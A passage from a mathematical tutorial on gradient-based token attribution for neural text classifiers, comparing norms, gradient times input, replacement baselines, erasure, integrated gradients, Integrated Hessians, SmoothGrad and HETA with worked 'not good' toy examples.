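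For the third sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the standard network's weights fell on "the plot is interesting", with almost none on "I hate the movie", yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently labelled the clause positive. So the first clause must have decided the full sentence's label, despite its low weights. The LSTM's weights fell on the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's on both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".

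Part of the problem is how Li and colleagues displayed the first derivatives, although they blame the roughness of the derivatives themselves. The heatmaps show absolute values, so a clause that pulls the score towards "positive" looks the same as one that pulls it towards "negative". Bright cells for "the plot is interesting" could mean that the clause pushed the score away from the class the network predicted. The plotted numbers are also derivatives of the loss, so they include a factor that depends on the network's confidence. This makes the colours comparable within one heatmap but not between networks.

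In the same paper, Li and colleagues also made an early attempt to reduce the derivatives to one number per word. They trained a network to read a sentence and reproduce it, using 4 million English sentences and 1,000 dimensions per word. For each word the network produced, they averaged the absolute derivatives over the 1,000 dimensions of each earlier word. When the network was about to produce "hate", the input around "hate" had the most weight. Later in the sentence, the weight moved from the input to the words the network had already written. For "boring", the network depended more on its own "plot" and "is" than on "boring" in the input.

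### Why a single dimension's weight means little

The columns generally can't be interpreted individually, because the same classifier can be written in many coordinate systems. If "hate" has a large weight in dimension 17, for example, that doesn't mean the dimension stands for anything in particular.

Take any invertible matrix $A$ and replace every embedding $e$ in the vocabulary by $e'=Ae$. Then change the network so that it multiplies each embedding by $A^{-1}$ before doing anything else. The new classifier computes $S'(e')=S(A^{-1}e')$ and gives every text exactly the same score as before. By the chain rule, a token's gradient becomes

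$$w'=(A^{-1})^\top w.$$

A small change $d$ to the old embedding corresponds to $Ad$ in the new coordinates, and $w'\cdot Ad=w\cdot d$. The tangent model therefore predicts the same effect for each change in either coordinate system, but the individual weights can take almost any values, depending on $A$. For example, if $A$ multiplies the second entry by 10, the weight on that entry is divided by 10.

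Rotations can also move weight between dimensions. In the "not good" example from the previous section, the gradient at "not" is $(0,-4)$. Rotating the embedding space by 45 degrees turns it into $(2.83,-2.83)$. The weight was entirely on one dimension and is now equal in size on two, with opposite signs, but the classifier's behaviour hasn't changed.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that this freedom exists in word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets of ready-made embeddings. Their training objective depends only on the product $UV$ of a context matrix $U$ and a word matrix $V$. Since $(UC^{-1})(CV)=UV$ for every invertible $C$, the embeddings $CV$ fit the text exactly as well as $V$.

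Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove a similar result for rotations and reflections in transformers with RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Rotating the embedding matrix and adjusting the later weight matrices to match leaves the outputs unchanged. They use this to compress language models by rotating the vectors so that some dimensions hardly matter, then deleting those dimensions. LayerNorm, an older operation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction breaks the symmetry because it singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

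Training may still favor particular coordinates, even though a network could work equally well in any. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates inside transformers do have special significance, contrary to what the theory suggests. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each dimension. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, supports this explanation. Rotating the starting point of plain gradient descent rotates its solution in the same way, but Adam reaches a different solution. Two transformers that initially differed only by a rotation no longer did after Adam's first step.

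Li and colleagues also noticed that a few dimensions seemed to mark negation in plots of phrase vectors. So a dimension may have a meaning, but someone has to establish that meaning separately before the dimension's weight is useful. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the rotation result for a linear model with embeddings and recommends interpreting relationships between embeddings rather than their coordinates.

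### Norms and the signed mean

The most common way to condense a row is to take its length. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, $\sum_j|w_j|$, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_jw_j^2}$. For "not good", both norms are 4 for "not" and 1 for "good".

Each norm is the answer to a worst-case question. Suppose someone may change every entry of a token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to move the score as far as possible. To first order, the best strategy is to raise the entries with positive weights by $\varepsilon$ and lower the ones with negative weights by $\varepsilon$. The score then changes by

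$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|,$$

which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, the best direction is along the gradient itself, and the score changes by $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm. The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues took over the three colours of a pixel, also fits this pattern. It applies when the sizes of the changes to all entries may add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so that it is best to spend everything on one entry.

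The norm of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding measures how sensitive the score is to that embedding. It has no sign, because if a small change to the embedding raises the score, the opposite change lowers it. It also doesn't measure the effect of replacing the token with another word, because the direction that changes the score fastest usually leads to a point in the embedding space that matches no word.

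Averaging the signed entries, $\frac1D\sum_jw_j$ for $D$ dimensions, keeps a sign. The average is $\frac1D$ times the rate at which the score changes when one adds the same small number to every entry of the embedding. But the direction $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ has no particular relation to a word's meaning, and the average depends on the choice of coordinates. In the rotated version of "not good", the entries for "not" are $2.83$ and $-2.83$, so their mean is zero even though "not" is the most influential word in the text.

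With LayerNorm, the mean of the gradient can be zero for every token. Adding the same number to every entry of a token's embedding raises their mean by that number, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If the embeddings reach the rest of the network only through LayerNorm, this change has no effect on the score, so the entries of each token's gradient must sum to zero. BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers build on, applies LayerNorm to its input embeddings, so differences between tokens in the signed mean of the gradient at that point are only rounding errors. This may be why the signed mean did very poorly on BERT when *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of condensing the gradient.

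The word "mean" causes some confusion in this literature. Bastings and colleagues use it for the signed average. They note that a later paper adopted this average, citing *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), which compares a mean with the L2 norm for several gradient methods. But in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), "mean aggregation" of the plain gradient averages the absolute values, which gives the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions. It therefore ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does and has none of the problems of the signed mean. Interpreting a study's results for "the mean gradient" requires checking whether it averaged signed or absolute values.

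*Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) used the signed sum to train networks to base their predictions on words that annotations mark as evidence. It added a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient entries of a marked word had a negative sum. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a children's book contains the name that fills a blank in a question. Without the penalty, the sum was positive for only 52.3% of the marked words, even though the network relied on them. Removing these words cut the share of positive examples that it recognised from 76.3% to 30.2%. With the penalty, 98.2% of the marked words had a positive sum, but removing them reduced this share only slightly more than before (a relative drop of 61.8% instead of 60.4%). It seems that training can make the sum positive without changing much about which words the network needs.

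### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient norm may correctly measure the effect of small changes and still not be what people want from an explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every input, so a map of $w$ can't show what was important in a particular image. They think a milder form of this problem affects non-linear networks and explains why gradient maps of photographs often highlight irrelevant areas.

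Likewise, in the earlier bag-of-words example, the derivative with respect to the count of "hate" is −3 in every review, even in reviews where the word doesn't appear and so contributes nothing to the score.

Suppose a classifier adds up the embeddings of all tokens and applies a linear function to the sum, $S=v\cdot(e_1+\dots+e_n)+c$. The gradient with respect to each token's embedding is $v$, so every token in every text has the same gradient norm, and a weight based on that norm treats "hate" as exactly as important as "the".

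Multiplying by the input repairs this. Gradient times input is the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, $w_t\cdot e_t$, and in the additive classifier it equals $v\cdot e_t$, precisely what the token adds to the score. Fong and Vedaldi derive it by asking about a different kind of change. Multiply the token's embedding by a number $m$, where $m=1$ leaves it alone and $m=0$ deletes it. The derivative of the score with respect to $m$ at $m=1$ is

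$$\frac{d}{dm}S(me_t)\Big|_{m=1}=w_t\cdot e_t,$$

where the other tokens stay fixed. If the score kept changing at this rate all the way down to $m=0$, it would fall by $w_t\cdot e_t$. So gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop if a zero vector took the token's place.

For "not good" this gives $(0,-4)\cdot(0,1)=-4$ for "not" and $(-1,0)\cdot(2,0)=-2$ for "good". Both weights are negative because zeroing either word would raise the score from −2. The weights add up to −6 rather than to the score because the tangent model also has a constant, $b=4$. *Relation Extraction with Explanation* (Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues, 2020) derives both gradient times input and the L1 norm from the Taylor expansion of a logit, and equates gradient times input with the linear approximation, which is correct only up to the constant. The L1 norm does not strictly follow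 from the expansion either, because the expansion contains signed products with the input, not absolute values.

The word "so" in "so good" shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Its embedding is $(0,0)$, so its gradient times input is zero and it adds nothing to the score. But its gradient is $(0,-4)$, whose norm of 4 is the largest in the text. A change at this position could lower the score most, because replacing "so" with "not" would turn it from 2 to −2. The contribution is useful for explaining why the classifier chose "positive", and the norm for finding an attack on the classifier.

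Denil and colleagues found that differentiating with respect to the 1 in a word's one-hot vector gives the same product. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) calls this the gradient of the "hot" entry and compares it with the L2 norm. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum as a third common option. It also gives the usual reason for combining the weights on dimensions into one, which is that the embedding dimensions are not interpretable.

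Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, describe gradient times input as a simulation of removing the word. The description is slightly inexact, because real removal makes the words on either side neighbours, whereas a zero vector keeps the word's place in the sequence. Even so, the two methods gave similar results in one of their experiments. They took positive film reviews with the word "great", replaced it with a synonym such as "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front of it. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting sentences from the most negative weight to the most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient times input and 1.68 when they actually removed each word and measured the change in the network's confidence.

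Wallace and colleagues consider this a failure of both methods, because "terribly wonderful" is high praise. They prefer a measure based on similar training examples, which gave "terribly" an average rank of 7.9. But removing the word raised the network's confidence more than removing almost any other word did. Although a negative weight on "terribly" is implausible to a reader, it seems to accurately reflect a flaw in the network.

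### Choosing what takes the token's place

A zero vector is only one possible replacement. If a token's embedding changes from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$ and everything else stays fixed, the first-order expansion gives

$$S(\text{old})-S(\text{new})\approx w\cdot(e_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{new}}).$$

This is the most general of the signed token weights, and gradient times input is the special case $e_{\text{new}}=0$. A positive value means that the old token gives a higher score than the new one would. The gradient $w$ doesn't depend on the replacement, so after one backward pass, testing each replacement takes only a dot product.

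A token's weight can vary a lot with the replacement it is compared against. Let "bad" have the embedding $(-2,0)$. Compared with a zero vector, "good" in "not good" has a weight of −2. Compared with "bad", it has a weight of $(-1,0)\cdot(4,0)=-4$, which correctly predicts that "not bad" scores 2. "Good" has no single importance here, because the first weight estimates the classifier's response to a neutral word in its place and the second estimates the response to the opposite word.

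When the question is about a token's presence, the replacement should be a baseline that stands for an absent token. Bastings and colleagues list several candidates, including the zero vector, the average embedding, and the special tokens that models use for unknown words, masked words and padding (the filler that brings short texts to a common length). They discuss these baselines for Integrated Gradients, but the same choice arises here.

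The zero vector usually isn't a neutral choice, because where zero lies in an embedding space is as arbitrary as the directions of the axes. Suppose we subtract 1 from the second entry of every embedding in the toy vocabulary and change the network to add it back. "Not" now has the embedding $(0,0)$ and "so" has $(0,-1)$. All scores and gradients stay the same, but the gradient times input of "not" goes from −4 to 0. The weight relative to "so" is still $(0,-4)\cdot(0,1)=-4$, because the difference between two embeddings doesn't depend on where zero is.

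The following table collects the weights of "not" and "good", in that order, for four versions of the toy classifier that give identical scores to every text:

| Token weight | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second entry times 10 | Second entry minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 4, 1 | 5.66, 1.41 | 0.4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| L2 norm | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Signed mean | −2, −0.5 | 0, −0.71 | −0.2, −0.5 | −2, −0.5 |
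| Gradient times input | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Replacement by "so" | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | −4, −2 |

Rotation doesn't change the L2 norm, but stretching one dimension reverses the order of the two words. The L1 norm can change under rotation too. A gradient of $(1,1)$ has a larger L1 norm than one of $(1.5,0)$, but a smaller one after both are rotated by 45 degrees. Gradient times input stays the same under every linear change of coordinates, but not when the origin moves. Only the comparison with an actual embedding is the same in all four versions. This is a good reason to use a real token as the baseline, but it doesn't settle which token to use or whether the linear estimate is accurate over the distance between two embeddings.

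### Replacement weights as training rewards

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter in practice. It uses the replacement formula to train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions to problems and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high rewards. A simple reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback by reading the solution and scoring each step. But a step may contain hundreds of tokens, and they all get the same score.

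Wu and colleagues want to know which tokens in a step were responsible for its score. They define a token's influence as the change in the reward $R$ when a "null token" takes its place, and they estimate it to first order:

$$I_t=R(\text{original})-R(\text{token }t\text{ replaced})\approx w_t\cdot(e_t-e_{\text{null}}).$$

Here $w_t$ is the gradient of the reward at token $t$. The estimate removes the need to run the reward model separately for every token.

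They then discard the sign. Each token receives the step's reward plus a bonus in proportion to $|I_t|$:

$$R_t=R_{\text{step}}+\eta\,\frac{|I_t|}{\sum_s|I_s|}\,R_{\text{step}},$$

with $\eta=0.5$ and the sum running over the tokens of the step. For example, if a step has a reward of 0.8 and consists of three tokens with influences of 0.3, −0.1 and 0, the tokens receive 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. In a step with a negative reward, the most influential tokens get the largest penalty. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, in which the second token would get 0.7 because it lowered the reward.

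The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards.

| Reward in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step reward, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6 |
| Redistributed over tokens, null token: end-of-turn marker | 50.3 |
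| Redistributed, null token: zero vector | 51.4 |
| Redistributed, null token: mean of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Redistributed, null token: padding token | 53.8 |
| Redistributed with signs, null token: padding token | 52.6 |

With the padding token as the baseline, redistribution adds 3.2 points to the score from step rewards alone. With the end-of-turn marker, which signals that a response is complete, the whole benefit disappears. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker is far from neutral for a reward model, which judges responses, so putting it in the middle of a step adds information instead of removing it. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean don't have this problem, but neither appeared in the reward model's training, and the first-order estimate may be less reliable there. The padding token is a real token that hardly ever occurs inside a solution. These explanations are reasonable,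 but Wu and colleagues don't test them separately or give error margins for the gaps of one or two points.

Discarding the sign helped, which is odd because the sign is the replacement formula's main advantage over a norm. Wu and colleagues suspect an imbalance between positive and negative influences within a step. In the unsigned version, the bonuses in a step always add up to $\eta R_{\text{step}}$. With signs, the total depends on which kind of influence prevails, so a correct step can receive a lower total reward than it would without redistribution. The result may therefore be better evidence about how to share out rewards than about whether the signs are correct.

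All these figures measure how well a model learned from the token weights, so they are only indirect evidence about the weights. Even a rough indication of which tokens matter could help training. Wu and colleagues concede that the influence scores can be noisy, so they let every token keep the step's own reward, which limits the harm a bad estimate can do. A direct check would replace tokens one at a time, run the reward model again and compare the true change in reward with the estimate. The paper defines the exact influence but does not report this comparison.

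## What the linear model leaves out

The remainder $r(d)$, the tangent model's error for a change $d$, shrinks faster than the change does. This doesn't guarantee a small error for text, because deleting a word is a change of a fixed and possibly large size. Determining the error for a given change requires looking at the second derivatives.

### Curvature and the size of the error

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the weight on embedding entry $i$ changes as entry $j$ changes. If these derivatives exist and are continuous between $e_0$ and $e_0+d$, Taylor's theorem gives

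$$r(d)=\tfrac12\,d^\top H(\xi)\,d$$

for some point $\xi$ on the line between the two inputs. The location of $\xi$ is usually unknown, so in practice one uses a bound. Let $\lambda$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere on that line, which is the strongest curvature in any direction. Then

$$|r(d)|\le\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\|d\|^2.$$

Doubling the change can quadruple the error. The error bound depends on the curvature along the whole line from $e_0$ to the changed point, so low curvature at $e_0$ alone doesn't guarantee a small error.

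In "not good", the score is $S=a(1-2n)$ with $a=2$ and $n=1$. On these two entries the Hessian is the same everywhere:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so $\lambda=2$. Setting both embeddings to zero changes $a$ by −2 and $n$ by −1. The squared length of this change is 5, and the bound on the error is also 5. The actual error, worked out earlier, is 4. If only "not" is set to zero, the bound is 1 but the actual error is zero. The bound has to hold for the worst direction, so the error for a particular change may be much smaller.

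Networks that consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs don't meet the theorem's condition. Their score is made of flat pieces that join at creases. Within a piece the tangent model is exact and the Hessian is zero, so the whole error comes from crossing creases. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining Explanations* that earlier Hessian-based methods find no interactions in such networks. Without retraining the network, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which rounds off the crease and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows.

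### Interactions between tokens

The second-order term is easier to interpret when the Hessian is cut into blocks, one for each pair of tokens. Let $d_t$ be the part of the change that belongs to token $t$, and $H_{st}$ the block with the rows of token $s$ and the columns of token $t$. Then

$$\tfrac12\,d^\top H d=\tfrac12\sum_t d_t^\top H_{tt}\,d_t+\sum_{s<t}d_s^\top H_{st}\,d_t.$$

The first sum contains the curvature within each token's embedding. The second contains the interactions, where a change to one token alters the gradient at another. It has no factor of ½ because each pair occurs twice in the matrix. If only one token changes, the second sum is zero.

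The toy classifier has no curvature within tokens, only an interaction:

| Change to "not good" | True score | Tangent model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" set to zero | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "good" set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The interaction term for the last row is $(-1)(-2)(-2)=-4$, which accounts for the entire gap. The tangent model adds a gain of 4 from removing "not" to a gain of 2 from removing "good". But once "not" is gone, "good" counts in favour of the positive class, so removing it lowers the score by 2 instead of raising it by 2.

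The true changes in the score are 4 for one word, 2 for the other, and 2 for both together. No linear function can produce all three, because it would give 4 + 2 = 6 for both words together. So any list with one number per token gets at least one of them wrong, whichever method computed it.

Listing the interactions between tokens as well takes much more computation and memory. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens. If each token has 4,096 dimensions, the Hessian of the score has about 17 trillion entries.

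### Saturation

Now suppose the toy classifier passes its score through tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid but with a range from −1 to 1. For "not good" the output is $\tanh(-2)=-0.964$. The slope of tanh at −2 is 0.071, so the derivative with respect to $n$ shrinks from −4 to −0.283.

Setting "not" to zero raises the output from −0.964 to 0.964, an increase of 1.93, but the tangent model predicts an increase of only 0.28. The prediction is too low because the output is saturated. It is so close to its minimum that small changes to the input hardly affect it, although a large change can still move it to the other end of its range.

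In this example, the estimate for removing "good" is too small by the same factor (0.14 instead of 0.96), so the token ranking is unchanged, as it was with the sigmoid. Differentiating the score before tanh removes the problem. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can affect some tokens and not others.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ its derivative is zero, even though $f$ is 1 there and 0 at $x=0$. Suppose a hidden unit applies $f$ to the sum of the evidence from two words, "great" and "wonderful", which contribute 1 each. Both words then have a gradient of zero, so any word that acts through an unsaturated unit will outrank them, however little it matters. This may be why the decisive clause had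 almost no weight in the earlier sentence with "though".

Adding the second-order term, computed at the original input, can recover much of the lost effect, but not reliably. With tanh, it improves the prediction for removing "not" from 0.28 to 1.37, against a true increase of 1.93. But if the classifier doubles its score before applying tanh, the true increase is 2.00, while the first-order prediction is 0.01 and the second-order prediction is 0.10. Deep in a flat region, the first and second derivatives are both close to zero, so they barely reflect the change in score that occurs elsewhere between the two inputs.

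### Erasing words

The most direct remedy is to change the input and measure how the score changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed this in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, after Li had led the 2015 heatmap study. They criticised first derivatives for relying on the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features.

That objection is a little too broad. The assumption is needed only when someone reads a token's weight as the effect of removing the token, though most people do read heatmaps that way.

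Their alternative is to erase a word, run the network again and compare $L=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The importance of the word is the relative increase,

$$\frac{L_{\text{erased}}-L}{L},$$

averaged over the test examples that contain it. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the reported scores follow this one.) They applied it to three recurrent networks that sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. In the bidirectional LSTM, the top word was "masterpiece" with a score of 104. The same word scored 32 in the ordinary LSTM, while the top word in the standard recurrent network, "pathetic", reached only 8.3.

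Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words. But their score is divided by $L$, so it also depends on the network's confidence before erasing the word. A word scores 68 if erasing it lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5, but only 1.4 if erasing it lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.3. Part of the gap between the networks could be because the LSTMs were more confident in their answers.

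A negative score means that erasing the word improves the network's prediction. Erasing "bonehead" from the very positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" reduced $L$ by 82%. Lists of such words help find errors, and they showed that the network did poorly on irony, concessions, and phrases like "I should be enjoying this".

Erasure measures the exact change in score when words are removed, so it has no remainder. But if it removes one word at a time, it misses interactions just as the tangent model does. Zeroing each word of "not good" in turn gives −4 and −2, the same as gradient times input. For "great" and "wonderful" in the saturated unit, it gives zero for both, since either word alone keeps the output at 1. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore also use reinforcement learning to train a second model that looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the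 network's decision. This search can reveal that either of two words is enough to sustain the decision, but it has to try many combinations and returns a set of words rather than a weight for each.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues keep the gradient but don't rely on a single point. Their method is integrated gradients, mentioned earlier, and its path is the straight line from a baseline $e'$ to the real input $e$:

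$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(e_j-e'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_j}\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

An embedding entry's weight is its total change from the baseline times the score's average derivative with respect to that entry. A token's weight is the sum of its entries' weights. For a linear score and a zero baseline, this equals gradient times input.

The weights add up exactly to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness. To prove it, let $g(\alpha)=S(e'+\alpha(e-e'))$ be the score at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. By the chain rule,

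$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_j(e_j-e'_j)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_j}\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $S(e)-S(e')$, on the left and the sum of all $\mathrm{IG}_j$ on the right. This also holds for a ReLU network, because the score is continuous and its derivative is missing only at isolated points.

This solves the problem with the saturated unit. As the input moves from zero to "great" and "wonderful", the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each word gets a weight of ½. The two weights add up to the unit's full output of 1.

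For "not good" without tanh, suppose the baseline has both embeddings at zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, $a=2\alpha$ and $n=\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $n$ is $-2a=-4\alpha$, which averages −2 along the path. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-2n=1-2\alpha$, which averages 0. "Not" therefore gets −2 and "good" gets 0, and their sum is −2, the true difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

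Integrated gradients gives "good" a weight of zero, although removing the word would change the score by 2. The score is $a-2an$, where "good" alone adds 2 and the interaction between the two words subtracts 4. The method splits the interaction equally between them, so "good" gets $2-2=0$, the same weight as a word that the classifier ignores. Completeness guarantees that the weights have the right total, but a single weight need not match the effect of removing that token.

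With tanh, the same baseline gives −1.25 for "not" and 0.29 for "good", compared with −0.28 and −0.14 for gradient times input. The weights add up to −0.96, as they should, so saturation of the output no longer shrinks them.

The equal split depends on the straight path. Any other smooth path from the baseline to the input also produces weights with the right total, and so does changing one word after the other:

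| Baseline | Path | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | Straight line | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both zero | "good" first, then "not" | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Both zero | "not" first, then "good" | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "so good" | Straight line | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| "not bad" | Straight line | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If two inputs play identical roles in the function and have the same values, they should get the same weight, and the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. Averaging over several paths can also ensure it, but can give different weights. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs from zero assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the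 choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

The baseline matters at least as much. In the last two rows of the table, the whole weight moves from "not" to "good" because the baseline changes from "so good" to "not bad". For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, though they acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid text. The position of zero in an embedding space is also arbitrary, as shown earlier. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a property that reduces this problem. If one shifts or stretches the input and baseline together and adjusts the model to match, the weights stay the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the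 baseline and path along with the weights. The table seems to support this advice, since all five rows are correct and a heatmap without its baseline would be ambiguous.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to get within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system. Completeness provides a check, because if the weights don't add up to the difference in scores, the sum needs more points.

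### Weights for pairs of words

Integrated gradients spreads interactions over the tokens without showing which tokens interacted, and Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions. In the XOR network, for example, with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, the derivative for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so the effects cancel and both weights are zero. Both weights are also zero when both inputs are 0, so the explanation is the same even though there are no effects to cancel.

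Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients a second time, to the weights themselves, and call the result Integrated Hessians. It asks how much entry $j$ contributed to the weight of entry $i$. For two different entries,

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(e_i-e'_i)(e_j-e'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2S}{\partial e_i\,\partial e_j}\big(e'+\alpha\beta(e-e')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

In one trained XOR network, all four inputs lie in flat regions, so the Hessian at each input is zero. Averaging the Hessian over the path still reveals the negative interaction.

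DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, rated the sentence "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" by itself counted as negative. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". This is only one example, but the interactions plausibly explain why DistilBERT got the sentence right and the convolutional network didn't. Single-token weights could not have provided that explanation.

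The entries $\Gamma_{ii}$, which are supposed to hold a token's effect apart from its interactions, require more caution to interpret. For "not good" with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians gives −1 for each of the two orders of the pair, 1 for "good" alone and −1 for "not" alone. The total of −2 is correct, but "not" has no effect by itself in this classifier, since the score is zero whenever $a$ is zero. The interaction is −4, and Integrated Hessians assigns half of it to the entries for single words.

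### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad addresses a different defect, gradients that fluctuate over very short distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the derivatives at a single pixel still varied considerably. They therefore add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

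$$\bar w=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\nabla S(e_0+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an input approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the score. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tested this on image models. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples brought little visible gain. The paper judged the maps by eye because it had no ground truth for them.

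SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, can smooth out small kinks in the score, but it doesn't restore what a linear model leaves out. In the "not good" example, the derivatives are linear in $a$ and $n$, so the noise averages out and the weights remain −4 and −1. In the saturated unit at $x=2$, the gradient stays practically zero unless the noise is large enough to reach below $x=1$. SmoothGrad also inherits the weaknesses of the method it averages, according to *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). For example, gradient times input still depends on where the origin of the input space lies.

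### Putting curvature into the token weight

Hessian-enhanced token attribution, or HETA, builds second derivatives into the explanation itself. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed it for language models that generate text, and the score is the log-probability of the next token. They motivate it with a lemma about the error of the gradient's prediction when a set of masked tokens gets its embeddings back. If $\Delta$ is that change, the error is

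$$\tfrac12\,\big|\Delta^\top H(\xi)\,\Delta\big|,$$

which is the Taylor remainder from above, expanded around the masked text. The lemma includes the same upper bound and adds a lower one. If every eigenvalue of $H(\xi)$ is at least $\mu$ in absolute value, the error is supposedly at least $\frac12\mu\|\Delta\|^2$.

The lower bound is false in general, because positive and negative curvature can cancel. On the two entries that matter in "not good", the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so $\mu=2$. The bound then requires an error of at least 1 when only "not" changes, but the true error is 0. Pramanik and colleagues correctly remark after the proof that the error may be small where signs cancel, but this contradicts the bound.

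The theorem that HETA has a smaller error than the gradient doesn't hold either. Its upper bound on HETA's absolute error is a term quadratic in the size of the change minus terms linear in it. For small changes this bound is negative, which is impossible for an absolute error. Support for HETA therefore has to come from its experiments.

The weight of token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i),\qquad \beta=\gamma=0.5.$$

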